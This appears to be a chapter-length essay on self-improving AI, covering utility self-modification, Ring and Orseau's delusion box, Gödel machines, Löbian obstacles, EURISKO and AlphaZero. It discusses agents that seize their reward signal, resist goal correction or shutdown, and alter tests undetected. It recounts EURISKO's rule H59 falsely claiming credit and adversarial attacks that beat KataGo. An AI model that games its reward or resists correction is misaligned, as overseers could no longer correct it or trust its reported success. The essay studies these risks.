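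The guarantee fails if either *u* or π′ changes. An agent that uses its present policy, π, in place of π′ assumes that it will keep acting as it does now, however it modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues called such an agent "ignorant". It can't distinguish a harmless edit from a ruinous one, so it may make either.

A self-improving system that starts from modest ability may well be ignorant in this sense, because predicting the effects of an edit to one's own code is hard. Its goal could drift over many edits, as the behaviour of some language models does when they train on their own experience. If it later learned to predict the effects of its edits, it would begin to protect whatever goal it had after the drift. Omohundro's argument would then apply just when the makers most wanted to correct the system.

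The other faulty agent judges each future by the utility function it will have then. Everitt and colleagues called this agent "hedonistic" and described one that plays chess through a text interface. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum value. It makes the change and then has no reason to play well. The realistic agent would not make this change, because its future self would stop trying to win and would lose more games.

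Realistic agents have their own drawbacks. If the makers gave such an agent the wrong goal, it would resist their attempts to fix it. If they meant it to learn its goal gradually by changing its utility function, it might modify itself to stop learning, since replacing its current goal would not help it achieve that goal. It might also remove any built-in tendency to explore if exploring lowered its expected utility.

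### Seizing the reward signal

An agent can also keep its goal and still fail to do what its makers intended, if the goal is to maximize a signal of success. For example, Omohundro's chess robot might have an internal register that counts its wins. If its utility is the number in that register, it can increase the number directly without playing chess.

In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave an idealised agent a "delusion box", a device that lets it rewrite its inputs before they reach it. They based the agent on AIXI, a theoretical design by Marcus Hutter that considers every computable environment and gives more weight to simpler ones. Rewards in their model run from 0 to 1, and an agent that seeks reward can set the box to deliver 1 forever. It will start using the box, at the latest, when its confidence that the box exists passes

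$$P = \frac{1}{2-\bar{r}}$$

where *r̄* is the average reward it expects without the box. If the agent expects half the maximum reward from honest work, it needs to be about 67% sure. If it expects 0.9, it needs to be about 91% sure. Doing the job well delays the switch but doesn't prevent it.

Ring and Orseau argued that an agent whose goal concerns what it observes would use a "delusion box", which lets it alter its own inputs, to give itself observations that meet the goal. An agent that tries to predict its inputs would use the box to make them easy to predict. Of their four agents, only the one that seeks knowledge would have no lasting use for the box, because it would learn nothing about the world from faked inputs.

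They then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box now only has to stop anything from changing the code that keeps its reward at 1. In a simplified case, they showed that its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to survive. So a system that has given up its assigned work may still be hard to switch off. They gave informal arguments, not proofs, for most of these results, and their agents have unlimited computing power.

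Everitt and colleagues noted that the theorem for realistic agents shows that the chess agent won't edit its utility function, but that the agent might still tamper with the chess program that reports its rewards. As a remedy, Omohundro suggested defining utility by what the makers want to happen in the world.

### Goals that refer to abandoned concepts

A goal about the world has to use some description of the world, and a system that learns may replace that description. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called the result an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is the set of things and states in its model. De Blanc imagined an agent trained in classical physics whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its makers defined by the movement of atoms. When the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly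 defined atoms, and the old utility function gives no value to any state in the new model.

A modest starting point makes this problem more likely. Programmers can write a goal by hand only in concepts they share with the first version of the system, and a much better version might abandon those concepts. Even a system that kept its original goal would then have to reinterpret it, and several interpretations might fit equally well.

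De Blanc proposed translating the goal automatically. His method looks for maps in both directions between the states of the old and new models, chosen so that each model's predictions match the other's as closely as possible. He tested it on an agent whose model was a corridor with four positions and whose goal was to stand at the right-hand end. The corridor turned out to have five. The method matched the right-hand ends of the two corridors, so the agent still aimed for the place that most people would choose.

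The middle position was harder to match, and the method treated it as roughly half the old corridor's second position and half its third. This ambiguity did not affect the goal of standing at the right-hand end, because the agent can see when it has reached an end. If the goal had been to stand in the second position from the left, the translated goal would have given full value to the new second position and about half to the middle one. De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and said it would need too much computation for large models.

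### The Gödel machine

One way to keep an agent from damaging its goal when it edits itself is to require a proof before each edit. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical system that does this. The system starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher that run side by side. It can rewrite any of its software, including the proof searcher. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial software, the possible behaviour of its environment, the rewards and costs it may meet, and its utility function.

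The proof searcher looks for a new program together with a proof of the statement

$$u(\text{switch to the new program now}) > u(\text{keep the present program})$$

The machine switches to a new program only after proving that, by its own utility function, switching now is better than waiting. Waiting includes continuing to search, so its value already accounts for any better rewrite the machine might find later. The value of switching also includes any later rewrites the new program might make. The machine can even change its utility function, but only if it proves that the change is better by the old one.

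These guarantees depend on the axioms. If the axioms contradict one another, the machine can prove anything, and if they describe the environment wrongly, a valid proof can lead to a harmful rewrite. Even with correct axioms, the proof concerns expected utility, so an individual rewrite may still turn out badly.

No proof shows that the utility function expresses what the makers want. Suppose they want working software and set the machine's utility to the number of tests its programs pass. A rewrite that only enabled reward hacking could then be a provable improvement, and the machine would adopt it even though the software still wouldn't work. Ring and Orseau also noted that the design would not stop an agent from using the delusion box. Schmidhuber himself described cases in which the machine gains most by becoming stupid. If it gets the most utility by pressing one lever as fast as possible,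 it may delete most of its software, including its proof searcher.

A Gödel machine could also stall, because it has to ignore every improvement that it cannot prove, and Gödel's work on the limits of formal proof implies that some true statements will always be out of reach. Time is the more practical limit. Schmidhuber's initial proof searcher tests short programs that generate proofs, giving shorter programs more time. If the program that would find the first useful proof consists of 20 instructions from a set of ten, the search could take about 10²⁰ times as many steps as running that program alone. The searcher's speed is theoretically optimal only up to a constant factor, which in this example is about 10²⁰. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids the search for proofs by testing its rewrites on benchmarks.

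### Trusting a successor

Another difficulty arises when an agent tries to prove something about a successor that will also make proofs. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in 2013. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky's announcement of their paper, describes agents that approve building very similar agents, which in turn approve others, so the same goal repeats like a pattern of tiles.

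Suppose that agent A is deciding whether to build agent B, and that both use the same formal proof system, T.

1. A will build B only if it can prove, in T, that everything B does will be safe.
2. B will act only when it has a proof, in T, that the action is safe.
3. A can therefore prove that whenever B acts, T contains a proof that the action is safe.
4. To conclude that the action really is safe, A also needs to prove that whatever T proves to be safe is safe.

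T can't supply the last step. The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" for some statement φ, T can already prove φ itself. If T could prove this for every statement, it could prove it for "0 = 1", and would therefore prove that 0 = 1. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) describes the consequence as a proof system being unable to trust itself except when it already knows the answer. A would have to prove in advance that each of B's actions is safe, which means doing B's reasoning for it.

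Löb's proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Assume that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", and let L be the sentence "if T proves L, then φ". If T proved L, it could also prove that T proves L, because checking a proof is mechanical, and from these two facts it could prove φ. This reasoning can be carried out within T, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves φ". Combining this with the initial assumption, T proves "if T proves L, then φ", which is L. Since T proves L, it also proves that T proves L, and therefore proves φ.

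One way around the obstacle is to give B a weaker proof system than A's, because a strong system can prove that some weaker ones are reliable. But B must then give its own successor an even weaker system, and so on, which works against the aim of building better reasoners. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests another compromise, in which the successor is allowed to think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean making some parts of its source code permanently unchangeable. The machine would be easier to trust, but it could not improve those parts.

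Other proposals replace proof with something weaker. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes agents whose beliefs are consistent and based on strong evidence, but who don't always know whether they know something. Löb's theorem cannot be derived in the logic for these agents. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers a procedure that estimates a quantity from the available arguments and revises the estimate when new ones appear. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to prevent such a procedure from trusting itself, since the procedure can treat a conclusion as likely rather than certain.

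Demski, Hsia and Rapoport's *Understanding Trust* (2025) sketches results for agents that reason with probabilities, following Stuart Armstrong's observation that the obstacle doesn't apply to such agents. If an agent chooses its entire policy at the outset, and outcomes depend only on what it does and not on how it computes what to do, it never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof is short, but it requires the agent to settle every future decision in one enormous calculation, so the agent never has to trust a later version of itself to think.

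An agent that makes each decision as it comes may fail to coordinate with itself. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an agent presses a red or a green button twice, and someone erases its memory of the first choice before the second. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is more than two-thirds likely to be red, it should press red, and it can end up with $5 when $10 was available. Such an agent would have reason to change how it makes decisions. Demski and colleagues could rule this out only by assuming that no such coordination problems arise, which they found unsatisfying.

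The Löb obstacle is a limit on certainty, which most engineers never require. They test each new version and accept some risk. But small risks add up over many versions, as in the ten rewrites of the chess program, and a test measures only the behaviour it covers.

### Predicting a smarter agent

Agent A cannot work out B's decisions in advance, and people would face the same problem with any machine more intelligent than they are. This point is associated with the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Anyone who could predict a chess program's every move could play as well as the program. Yet a beginner facing a strong program can confidently predict the result, because he knows its goal is to win.

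*Understanding Trust* adopts Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's "Vingean principle", which requires any account of trust between agents to allow for this kind of ignorance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published further work on it. Its *New report* (2015) introduced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on "Vingean reflection", or how an agent can reason reliably about its own future versions.

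In his 2007 talk, Omohundro addressed the worry that a self-improving AI would be extremely unpredictable, since a person who understood today's version might not understand the next. He replied that one can predict a rational agent by looking for the action that most increases its expected utility. This works for outcomes and for obvious steps towards them, such as getting more computers, but less well for the details, because finding the best action may take as much intelligence as the agent has.

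All such predictions require knowing the system's goal, and past behaviour may not reveal it. Suppose a bug-repairing agent's goal is either to produce working programs or to pass tests, and its makers are 80% confident that it is working programs. While the agent is weak, repairing the bug may be the only way it can pass the tests, in which case it would behave identically with either goal. After a thousand successful repairs, the makers should still be only 80% confident, because every repair was equally likely under both goals. If the agent then improves enough to alter the tests without being noticed, the two goals lead to different behaviour, and the earlier repairs don't help the makers predict which they will get.

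This uncertainty matters more as the system becomes more capable. A weak agent with a slightly wrong goal may do mostly useful work, while a strong one is more likely to find cases where its goal differs from what its makers want. An agent's instrumental goals are fairly predictable even when its final goal is unknown, but one of the safest predictions is that it would resist having its goal corrected.

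### Systems without a fixed utility function

Many real systems have no utility function of the kind Omohundro described. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, is sceptical of the drives he expected. For example, an ordinary chess program's goal has meaning only within the chess positions it searches. Disabling the off switch is not a legal move, so the program would never consider it, however good its search became.

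Agents built on language models raise a different problem for the argument. They can reason about switches and computers, but their behaviour comes from the model's weights and the text they receive, and they have no separate goal that they could copy and protect. The same model may pursue different aims in response to different prompts. In many self-improving systems, an outside program compares the versions' scores and selects which one to keep. If a version with an altered goal scores well, the program will keep it regardless of the previous version's goal.

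Omohundro's reply to the first part of this objection was that self-improvement would push systems towards behaving as if they had a utility function, even if they did not begin with one. An agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley could drive round in circles forever, using up fuel without reaching a city it prefers to both of the others. An agent that examined itself would find and remove such weaknesses, and by a theorem from economics, an agent with none of them must act as if it maximised expected utility.

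He contrasted this with evolution, which removes only the weaknesses that cause trouble in practice. A bird once attacked its reflection in his family's car bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. Its ancestors had never encountered shiny bumpers. A self-improving system could look for such mistakes before making them.

The reply is weaker than it seems because, as Everitt and colleagues pointed out, any policy maximises some utility function when self-modification is impossible. For example, a utility function could assign the highest value to whatever the policy does. A system could therefore satisfy the theorem without caring about resources or its own survival. Those instrumental goals follow only if its utility depends on distant events in the world that it can influence. A system that plans many steps ahead towards such events has reasons to avoid being switched off, even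 if its preferences are not perfectly consistent. Experiments are needed to find out how far a particular system plans in this way.

The reply also doesn't predict which goal an inconsistent system would end up with. The traveller can escape the circle by dropping any one of its three preferences, and its existing preferences don't determine which. If it drops its preference for Palo Alto over Berkeley, Berkeley becomes its favourite city. If it drops one of the other two, its favourite becomes San Francisco or Palo Alto, depending on which one it drops.

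## EURISKO: a program that revised its own rules of thumb

EURISKO was an early program that changed its own methods without proof that the changes were safe or a single utility function to judge them by. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, conceived it in 1976 and worked on it into the early 1980s. It ran on heuristics, or rules of thumb, which could create, edit and delete other heuristics. EURISKO could therefore revise both its findings and the way it searched for improvements.

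### The predecessor that ran dry

Lenat built EURISKO because his earlier program, AM (Automated Mathematician), had stopped making progress. AM began with 115 concepts from set theory, the study of collections of objects, and 243 heuristics for exploring them. One heuristic was to examine the inverse of any interesting operation, which led AM from multiplication to divisors. Another was to look for extreme cases, which led it to primes, the numbers with only two divisors.

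In *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), the journalist George Johnson reports that after about 200 discoveries, AM started defining things that don't exist, such as numbers that are both odd and even. The share of its concepts that were worthwhile fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. AM could change its concepts but not its heuristics, and Lenat suspected that heuristics written for sets worked poorly for numbers. He added some new ones by hand, but the share rose only slightly, so he decided to let his next program, EURISKO, write its own heuristics.

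### How EURISKO stored and rated its rules

EURISKO stored each concept as a "unit", a record made up of named slots. A weapon's slots held facts such as its type and the damage it did, while a heuristic's slots held short pieces of code. One slot contained a quick test of whether the heuristic might be relevant, another contained a slower, more careful test, and others contained the actions to take. Because heuristics were also units, a heuristic that edited units could edit heuristics too.

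Most units had a rating called Worth, between 0 and 1,000, that changed with experience. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) gives the example of an energy gun in a war game. Its Worth started at 500 and fell to 100 after simulated battles showed that ships could carry enough armour to make the gun harmless. A second rating, for how much the unit had helped the program's own research, fell from 500 to 400 when attempts to find analogies between the energy gun and other weapons failed.

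EURISKO chose a topic, then a task from that topic's list, then the heuristics that might help with the task. Afterwards it recorded how long each heuristic had taken and what it had produced. Other heuristics could use these records to identify heuristics that needed revision.

### One revision from start to finish

Lenat describes what happened to a heuristic labelled H12:

1. H12 had worked many times. Another heuristic recommended generalising any operation with a record like that, so EURISKO added the task to its list.
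2. When the task's turn came, a further heuristic found that H12's quick test joined its conditions with AND. It made a copy of H12 with OR in place of AND.
3. The copy passed its quick test much more often. But it passed the careful test no more often than H12 did, and the quick test took about as long to run as before, so the change had only created wasted work.
4. EURISKO deleted the copy and wrote several new heuristics, any of which would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing AND with OR in a rule's conditions. A broader one prohibited any generalisation of the quick test, and another prohibited any change to the main connecting word in a slot.
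5. Most of these prohibitions were probably too sweeping, so EURISKO followed each one only some of the time and kept records of the results. The first became permanent, as did a variant of the second.

The edit failed because OR made the quick test too loose. For a rule that applies to operations that are both slow and frequently used, the test would also let through every slow operation that the program hardly ever uses. The edit itself improved nothing, but EURISKO ended up with two rules about how to edit rules, a meta-level improvement.

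EURISKO's edits to its own code went less well. The program was written in Lisp, which has a fast test, EQ, for whether two things are the same object in memory, and a slower one, EQUAL, for whether they have the same contents. EURISKO derived a rule to use EQ wherever possible and applied it to its own code. Most of these substitutions introduced bugs, though a few were improvements. EURISKO could also edit the code that controlled the order of its work, and Lenat says this "always resulted in bugs".

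### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO's best-known success came in Trillion Credit Squadron, a tournament for the science-fiction game Traveller. Each player designed a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Designing a single ship involved about 50 choices with around ten options each, which allowed roughly 10⁵⁰ possible designs. A fleet could contain up to 100 different ships.

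Lenat entered 146 units by hand to describe the weapons, the damage and the rules of battle. He also supplied a starting fleet of 20 large ships, each with one enormous gun, moderate armour and fairly high speed. The game's designers had used a mathematical model to work out the best fleet and arrived at a similar one.

At first EURISKO varied the fleet at random and simulated battles between the variants. After each battle it compared the two fleets and proposed general rules that would have favoured the winner. It checked these rules against earlier battles, and if several passed, it designed new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others. It soon found that more ships, smaller ships and heavier armour all helped. Later it arrived at a broader rule, that the best choice was usually near an extreme but not at it.

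The final fleet had 96 ships, just under the limit of 100. Most were slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. One was a tiny, agile ship that normal enemies could not hit. EURISKO had found the idea for this ship by accident, when a lifeboat survived many rounds of a simulated battle after the rest of its fleet was destroyed.

In July 1981 the fleet won all its battles in the national tournament, and most of its opponents gave up early. In a typical battle, EURISKO lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and sank only five, but the enemy had brought only 20. That left EURISKO with 81 ships against 15. After four exchanges, EURISKO had 46 ships and the enemy had one. In the final, Lenat explained that if he were losing, he could leave the tiny ship in front while the others withdrew for repairs, then start the battle again. His opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

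Experienced players hadn't expected such a fleet because they reasoned from what would work in a real battle. EURISKO had no knowledge of real battles and searched the rules as written, including their loopholes. For example, a hit on the crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Lenat wanted to win the tournament, so this was a legitimate success. If a navy had used the same simulation to choose real ships, exploiting such loopholes would have been reward hacking. The result was less surprising than it might seem, since a similar but less extreme fleet came second.

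The organisers changed the rules for 1982, partly by banning repairs. Lenat told Johnson that they announced the final version only about a week before the tournament, which would have been too late for EURISKO to find a winning fleet from scratch. But the general rules it had already learned still applied. Using the one about near-extremes, it quickly designed a ship with almost no defences. This ship played an important role in a new fleet of mostly fast, unarmoured ships, which also won. According to Lenat, the organisers then said they would end the tournaments if he entered and won again, so he withdrew.

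The second win is the best evidence that EURISKO's gains helped it make further gains, because rules from the first search appear to have shortened the second. But Lenat didn't publish how long each search took, and by 1982 he also had more experience guiding the program.

That guidance was substantial. After about every 12 hours of computing, Lenat read the results, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he understood and liked. EURISKO had spent 1,300 hours on the game by the time he wrote his paper, which implies about a hundred of these sessions. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%, saying neither could have won alone. EURISKO had produced all the unusual designs, but he had sometimes spotted errors that would have wasted much of its time.

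### The rule that took credit for other rules' work

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, soon had a Worth of 999, almost the highest possible. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but couldn't tell what made it so valuable. They monitored it and found that whenever another heuristic produced a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

This worked because EURISKO rewarded the rules named in the record of a discovery, and any rule could write in that record. H59 also had an advantage over rules that generated conjectures, because those rules would produce some bad ones, which counted against them. H59 added its name only to conjectures that already had a high rating, so it was credited only with successes.

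Adding a check for false claims of credit might not have helped, because the heuristics had access to all of EURISKO's code and could have changed the check too. Lenat found this kind of trick particularly hard to prevent. He eventually created a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the program could not modify. After that, only a person could fix flaws in the protected code.

Another heuristic, that all machine-created heuristics were terrible and should be deleted, nearly undid the program's work. EURISKO had created this heuristic too, and it was among the first the program deleted. Lenat called this lucky, since EURISKO could have deleted many useful rules before it. Johnson also mentions new heuristics that did little except trigger themselves repeatedly, trapping the program in an endless loop.

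### Why it stalled

EURISKO was still making discoveries when Lenat described it in 1983, but his paper contains signs of a limit. In mathematics, EURISKO ran for about 500 hours and considered a thousand new concepts, of which 200 proved interesting. These included 11 valuable heuristics and seven useful new kinds of slot. EURISKO spent roughly a quarter of its time trying to create heuristics and slots, so each useful one took about seven hours. None of the new heuristics was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory. In Traveller, EURISKO eventually ran out of things to try, and it merged the shrinking list of fleet-design tasks back into its general list for games.

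It had more success with three-dimensional microchips, a field that few people had explored. *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* (Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, 1982) reports some novel designs and design rules from three experiments. But only about one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting, and the search took ten times as much computing as designing the fleets. One design for a memory cell would have worked best on a Möbius strip, a loop with a half-twist.

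Lenat explained such limits by looking at why AM had worked. AM defined each concept as a short piece of Lisp, and Lisp is so well suited to mathematics that a small change often produced another meaningful concept. For example, replacing "set" with "list" in the definition of a set of sets gives a list of lists. This works only while definitions stay short. In a language with 20 symbols, there are 8,000 expressions of three symbols but 64 million of six, so useful ones become much harder to find by trial and error. As AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, its changes came to produce little of value.

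Heuristics were harder to revise from the start. In Lenat's early attempts, each had one block of code for its conditions and another for its actions, and many of these blocks were over a page long. Almost every edit made the rule useless or worse. Over six years, he and EURISKO divided the blocks among dozens of specialised slots. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three, and edits began to produce useful heuristics. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1984) attributes AM's limit to its failure to find powerful new heuristics for each new field it opened up. If this explanation is right, a program that improves itself must also keep improving the language it uses to describe itself. EURISKO did some of this by creating new kinds of slot, about one for every seven heuristics.

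Yudkowsky (2008), in *Recursion, Magic*, offered a different explanation during his debate with Robin Hanson. He thought EURISKO might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built, and in one sense more recursive than human thought, because it could revise the rules that revised its rules. But he argued that each improvement led to too few further improvements. He compared this to a compiler that optimises itself. If the first pass makes it 20% faster, the extra speed might let the second pass bring the gain to 24% and the third to 24.8%, but the total would never exceed 25%. In his view, EURISKO's edits were either blind or followed simple procedures, and it lacked "insight", the abstract knowledge that lets people ignore most possibilities.

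In the comments, Hanson objected that Yudkowsky had ignored Lenat's own conclusion that programs learn slowly because they know so little. Lenat had acted on this by starting Cyc, a project to enter a vast amount of common-sense knowledge by hand. Hanson found the idea plausible and pointed out that if knowledge matters more than a program's design, an AI is less likely to take off suddenly by redesigning itself. Yudkowsky replied with only a list of his earlier essays, which argue, among other things, that an AI needs to generate knowledge for itself.

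These explanations are compatible, because a program with more knowledge or a better language would also make fewer blind edits. Lenat's point about language has the most support, since edits began to work when the pieces of code got shorter, although he changed many other things in those six years. AM offers little support for the explanation that the program lacked knowledge. It improved only slightly when Lenat gave it more heuristics, but he added far too few to settle the question. Yudkowsky's explanation is the hardest to test because he gave no way to measure insight.

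Nobody ran the experiments that might have shown which explanation was right. In 1987 the computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure for AI because no follow-up studies had established why it succeeded or why it stopped. He noted that Lenat's thesis and his later paper with Brown gave different reasons.

### One main witness

Almost everything known about how EURISKO worked comes from Lenat, including the stories of H12 and H59, and he chose which examples to publish. The evidence for the tournament victories is stronger because they happened in public. Johnson was independent of the project, but he relied largely on interviews with Lenat and on Lenat's papers. Those papers also leave out a lot. In the forum thread *Let's reimplement EURISKO*, one reader reported spending half an hour on the papers without working out the program's main loop.

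Ken Haase wrote a new version of EURISKO, called Cyrano, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Like AM, it formed the concept of number from operations on sets, which suggests that AM's early discoveries did not depend on Lenat's involvement. But Haase (1987) also observed in *Discovery Systems* that AM had seemed promising, yet no "automated super-mathematicians" had followed. One lesson he drew was that a program needs "closure", meaning that it must be able to form new concepts from those it has already formed.

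Lenat said in later years that he had kept no copies of AM or EURISKO. In November 2023, a few months after his death, a programmer found the source code of both in an archive of Stanford's old computer files, where a password had protected it during his lifetime. White_Flame describes the find in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* and says that another programmer got EURISKO running "with almost no changes". That programmer, seveno4, has published a version, *EURISKO*, that anyone can run on a modern computer.

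Readers can use the code to check how EURISKO stored and edited its rules, but not yet how it won the tournaments. The archive contains Traveller files, but *Eurisko Lives*, a 2024 post on a Traveller forum, reported that the people restoring the program had promised to release that part and had not yet done so. Even with those files, a rerun would lack Lenat's daily decisions about which heuristics to delete and which to reward, though it could show how far EURISKO gets without his input.

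## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero: from random play to superhuman strength

DeepMind announced the Go program AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. Unlike EURISKO, which needed Lenat to judge its new rules, AlphaGo Zero needed no human judge because the rules of Go determine who wins. It started with random moves and trained for three days without human intervention. It then won 100 games to 0 against AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

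Training changed only the weights of AlphaGo Zero's neural network. The learning algorithm, which used finished games to update those weights, stayed the same throughout. A stronger network produced better games to learn from, so each gain helped with the next. But AlphaGo Zero never improved how it learned from a game, so it improved itself without any meta-level improvement. Ren and colleagues make the same distinction about Arthur Samuel's 1959 draughts program, which they class as an advanced learning system because its learning algorithm stayed fixed.

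### The self-play loop

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. They try to surround territory, and a player who completely surrounds a group of enemy stones captures it. AlphaGo Zero's network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move and a prediction of who will win. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a loop with four steps:

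1. The network guides a search. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations, each of which follows a line of play until it reaches a new position for the network to evaluate. The search favours moves that look good and moves that it has rarely tried.
2. The program chooses a move according to how often the search visited each one. Because the search looks ahead, its choice is usually much stronger than the network's own first choice. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends.
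3. Training adjusts the weights to bring the network's move probabilities closer to the search's, and its predictions closer to the actual results.
4. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over and generates the next games.

The third step minimises the quantity

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here *z* is the result of the game (1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and *v* is the network's prediction of it. For each move *a*, π is the search's probability and *p* is the network's. The last term discourages very large weights. If the network gives a move a 10% probability but the search, after looking ahead, gives it 60%, training pushes the network's figure towards 60%. The next search then starts with much of what the last one found and can improve on it.

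Search remained important even after training was complete. The fully trained program had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. On the Elo scale, a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

### Training times and results

During the three-day run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself. It overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours, which surprised Silver and colleagues because AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months. Learning was also smooth, although earlier research had suggested that self-play might make performance oscillate or cause the network to forget what it had learned. They then trained a network twice as deep for 40 days and 29 million games. It won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

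In December 2017, DeepMind applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. These games suited it less well, since their rules depend on where a piece stands and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, called the program AlphaZero. They trained a separate copy for each game, with almost identical settings, and removed the 400-game test. AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours, the shogi program Elmo in under two, and AlphaGo Lee after eight. The trained copies then played matches of 100 games:

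| Game | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero (three-day version) | 60 | – | 40 |

*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, calls it surprising that one design could master chess, shogi and Go. The strongest chess and shogi programs had relied on knowledge specific to each game, and AlphaZero was the first to be both general and strong.

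The training times are less surprising given the hardware. AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate games, so the four hours of chess training would have taken a single chip more than two years.

Three features of board games made this pace possible. The exact rules let the program simulate any line of play, and they gave every finished game a correct score. Games were also quick to play. AlphaGo Zero played about 19 a second during its three-day run, and a person playing ten a day would need over 1,300 years to match that. Most research lacks at least one of these advantages. A drug trial takes years, and no rulebook determines whether a scientific idea is worth pursuing. AlphaZero's rapid improvement is therefore weak evidence about the returns exponent for AI research.

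People also supplied much of the method, including the search algorithm and a network suited to a square grid. Before the 40-day run, DeepMind retuned the search settings using the network from the shorter run. This was a meta-level improvement, but it came from DeepMind rather than the self-play loop.

### Discoveries in the opening

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, but later played others more often. After ten hours of training, it most often played a weak corner move. By 47 hours, this had changed to a corner invasion common among professionals, which it later replaced with a previously unknown variation. In chess, AlphaZero independently found all 12 of the most popular human openings.

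AlphaGo Zero also learned Go in an unexpected order. One of the first things human beginners learn is the "ladder", a capturing sequence that can run right across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned it only late in training. Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network to imitate human experts. That network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's did, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within 24 hours. An observer could have predicted that AlphaGo Zero would try to win, but expert human play was a poor guide to how it would do so.

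Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, took the program's "creative new moves" as a sign that AI would multiply human ingenuity. Many professionals now study such play directly with KataGo, a free program trained by a similar method, by practising against it and using it to analyse games.

### How to beat a superhuman Go program

KataGo was far stronger than any human player, and three years of public use had exposed no serious weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for one by training a second program to beat it. Their attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could use KataGo's network to predict replies but could not see the weights.

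Wang and colleagues' first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. They then blocked this tactic and trained another attacker, using about 14% as much computing as KataGo's training. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

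The ring attack won 97.3% of games when KataGo ran 4,096 search simulations per move, which is enough for superhuman play. With ten million simulations, which would take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker lost to amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the attack from its games and used it without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

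KataGo was not the only program with this weakness. The same attack, without further training, sometimes beat two other superhuman programs, winning 6.1% of games against one and 3.5% against the other. Another team independently attacked a replica of AlphaZero and won 65% of games when the replica ran 800 simulations per move.

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after more training it won 47% of games against the improved version. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested a later version with more of this practice and two other defences. They trained new attackers against each, with these results when the defender ran 65,536 simulations per move:

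| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (May 2024 version) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against successive attackers | 42% |
| A different type of network | 78% |

The last defence tested whether the weakness came from the design of KataGo's network, which combines information from small patches of the board. KataGo's developer suspected that this design led to a local method of judging whether a group was safe, which failed for large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It had the same weakness, so they consider self-play itself a likely cause, though they don't rule out that a deeper transformer would do better.

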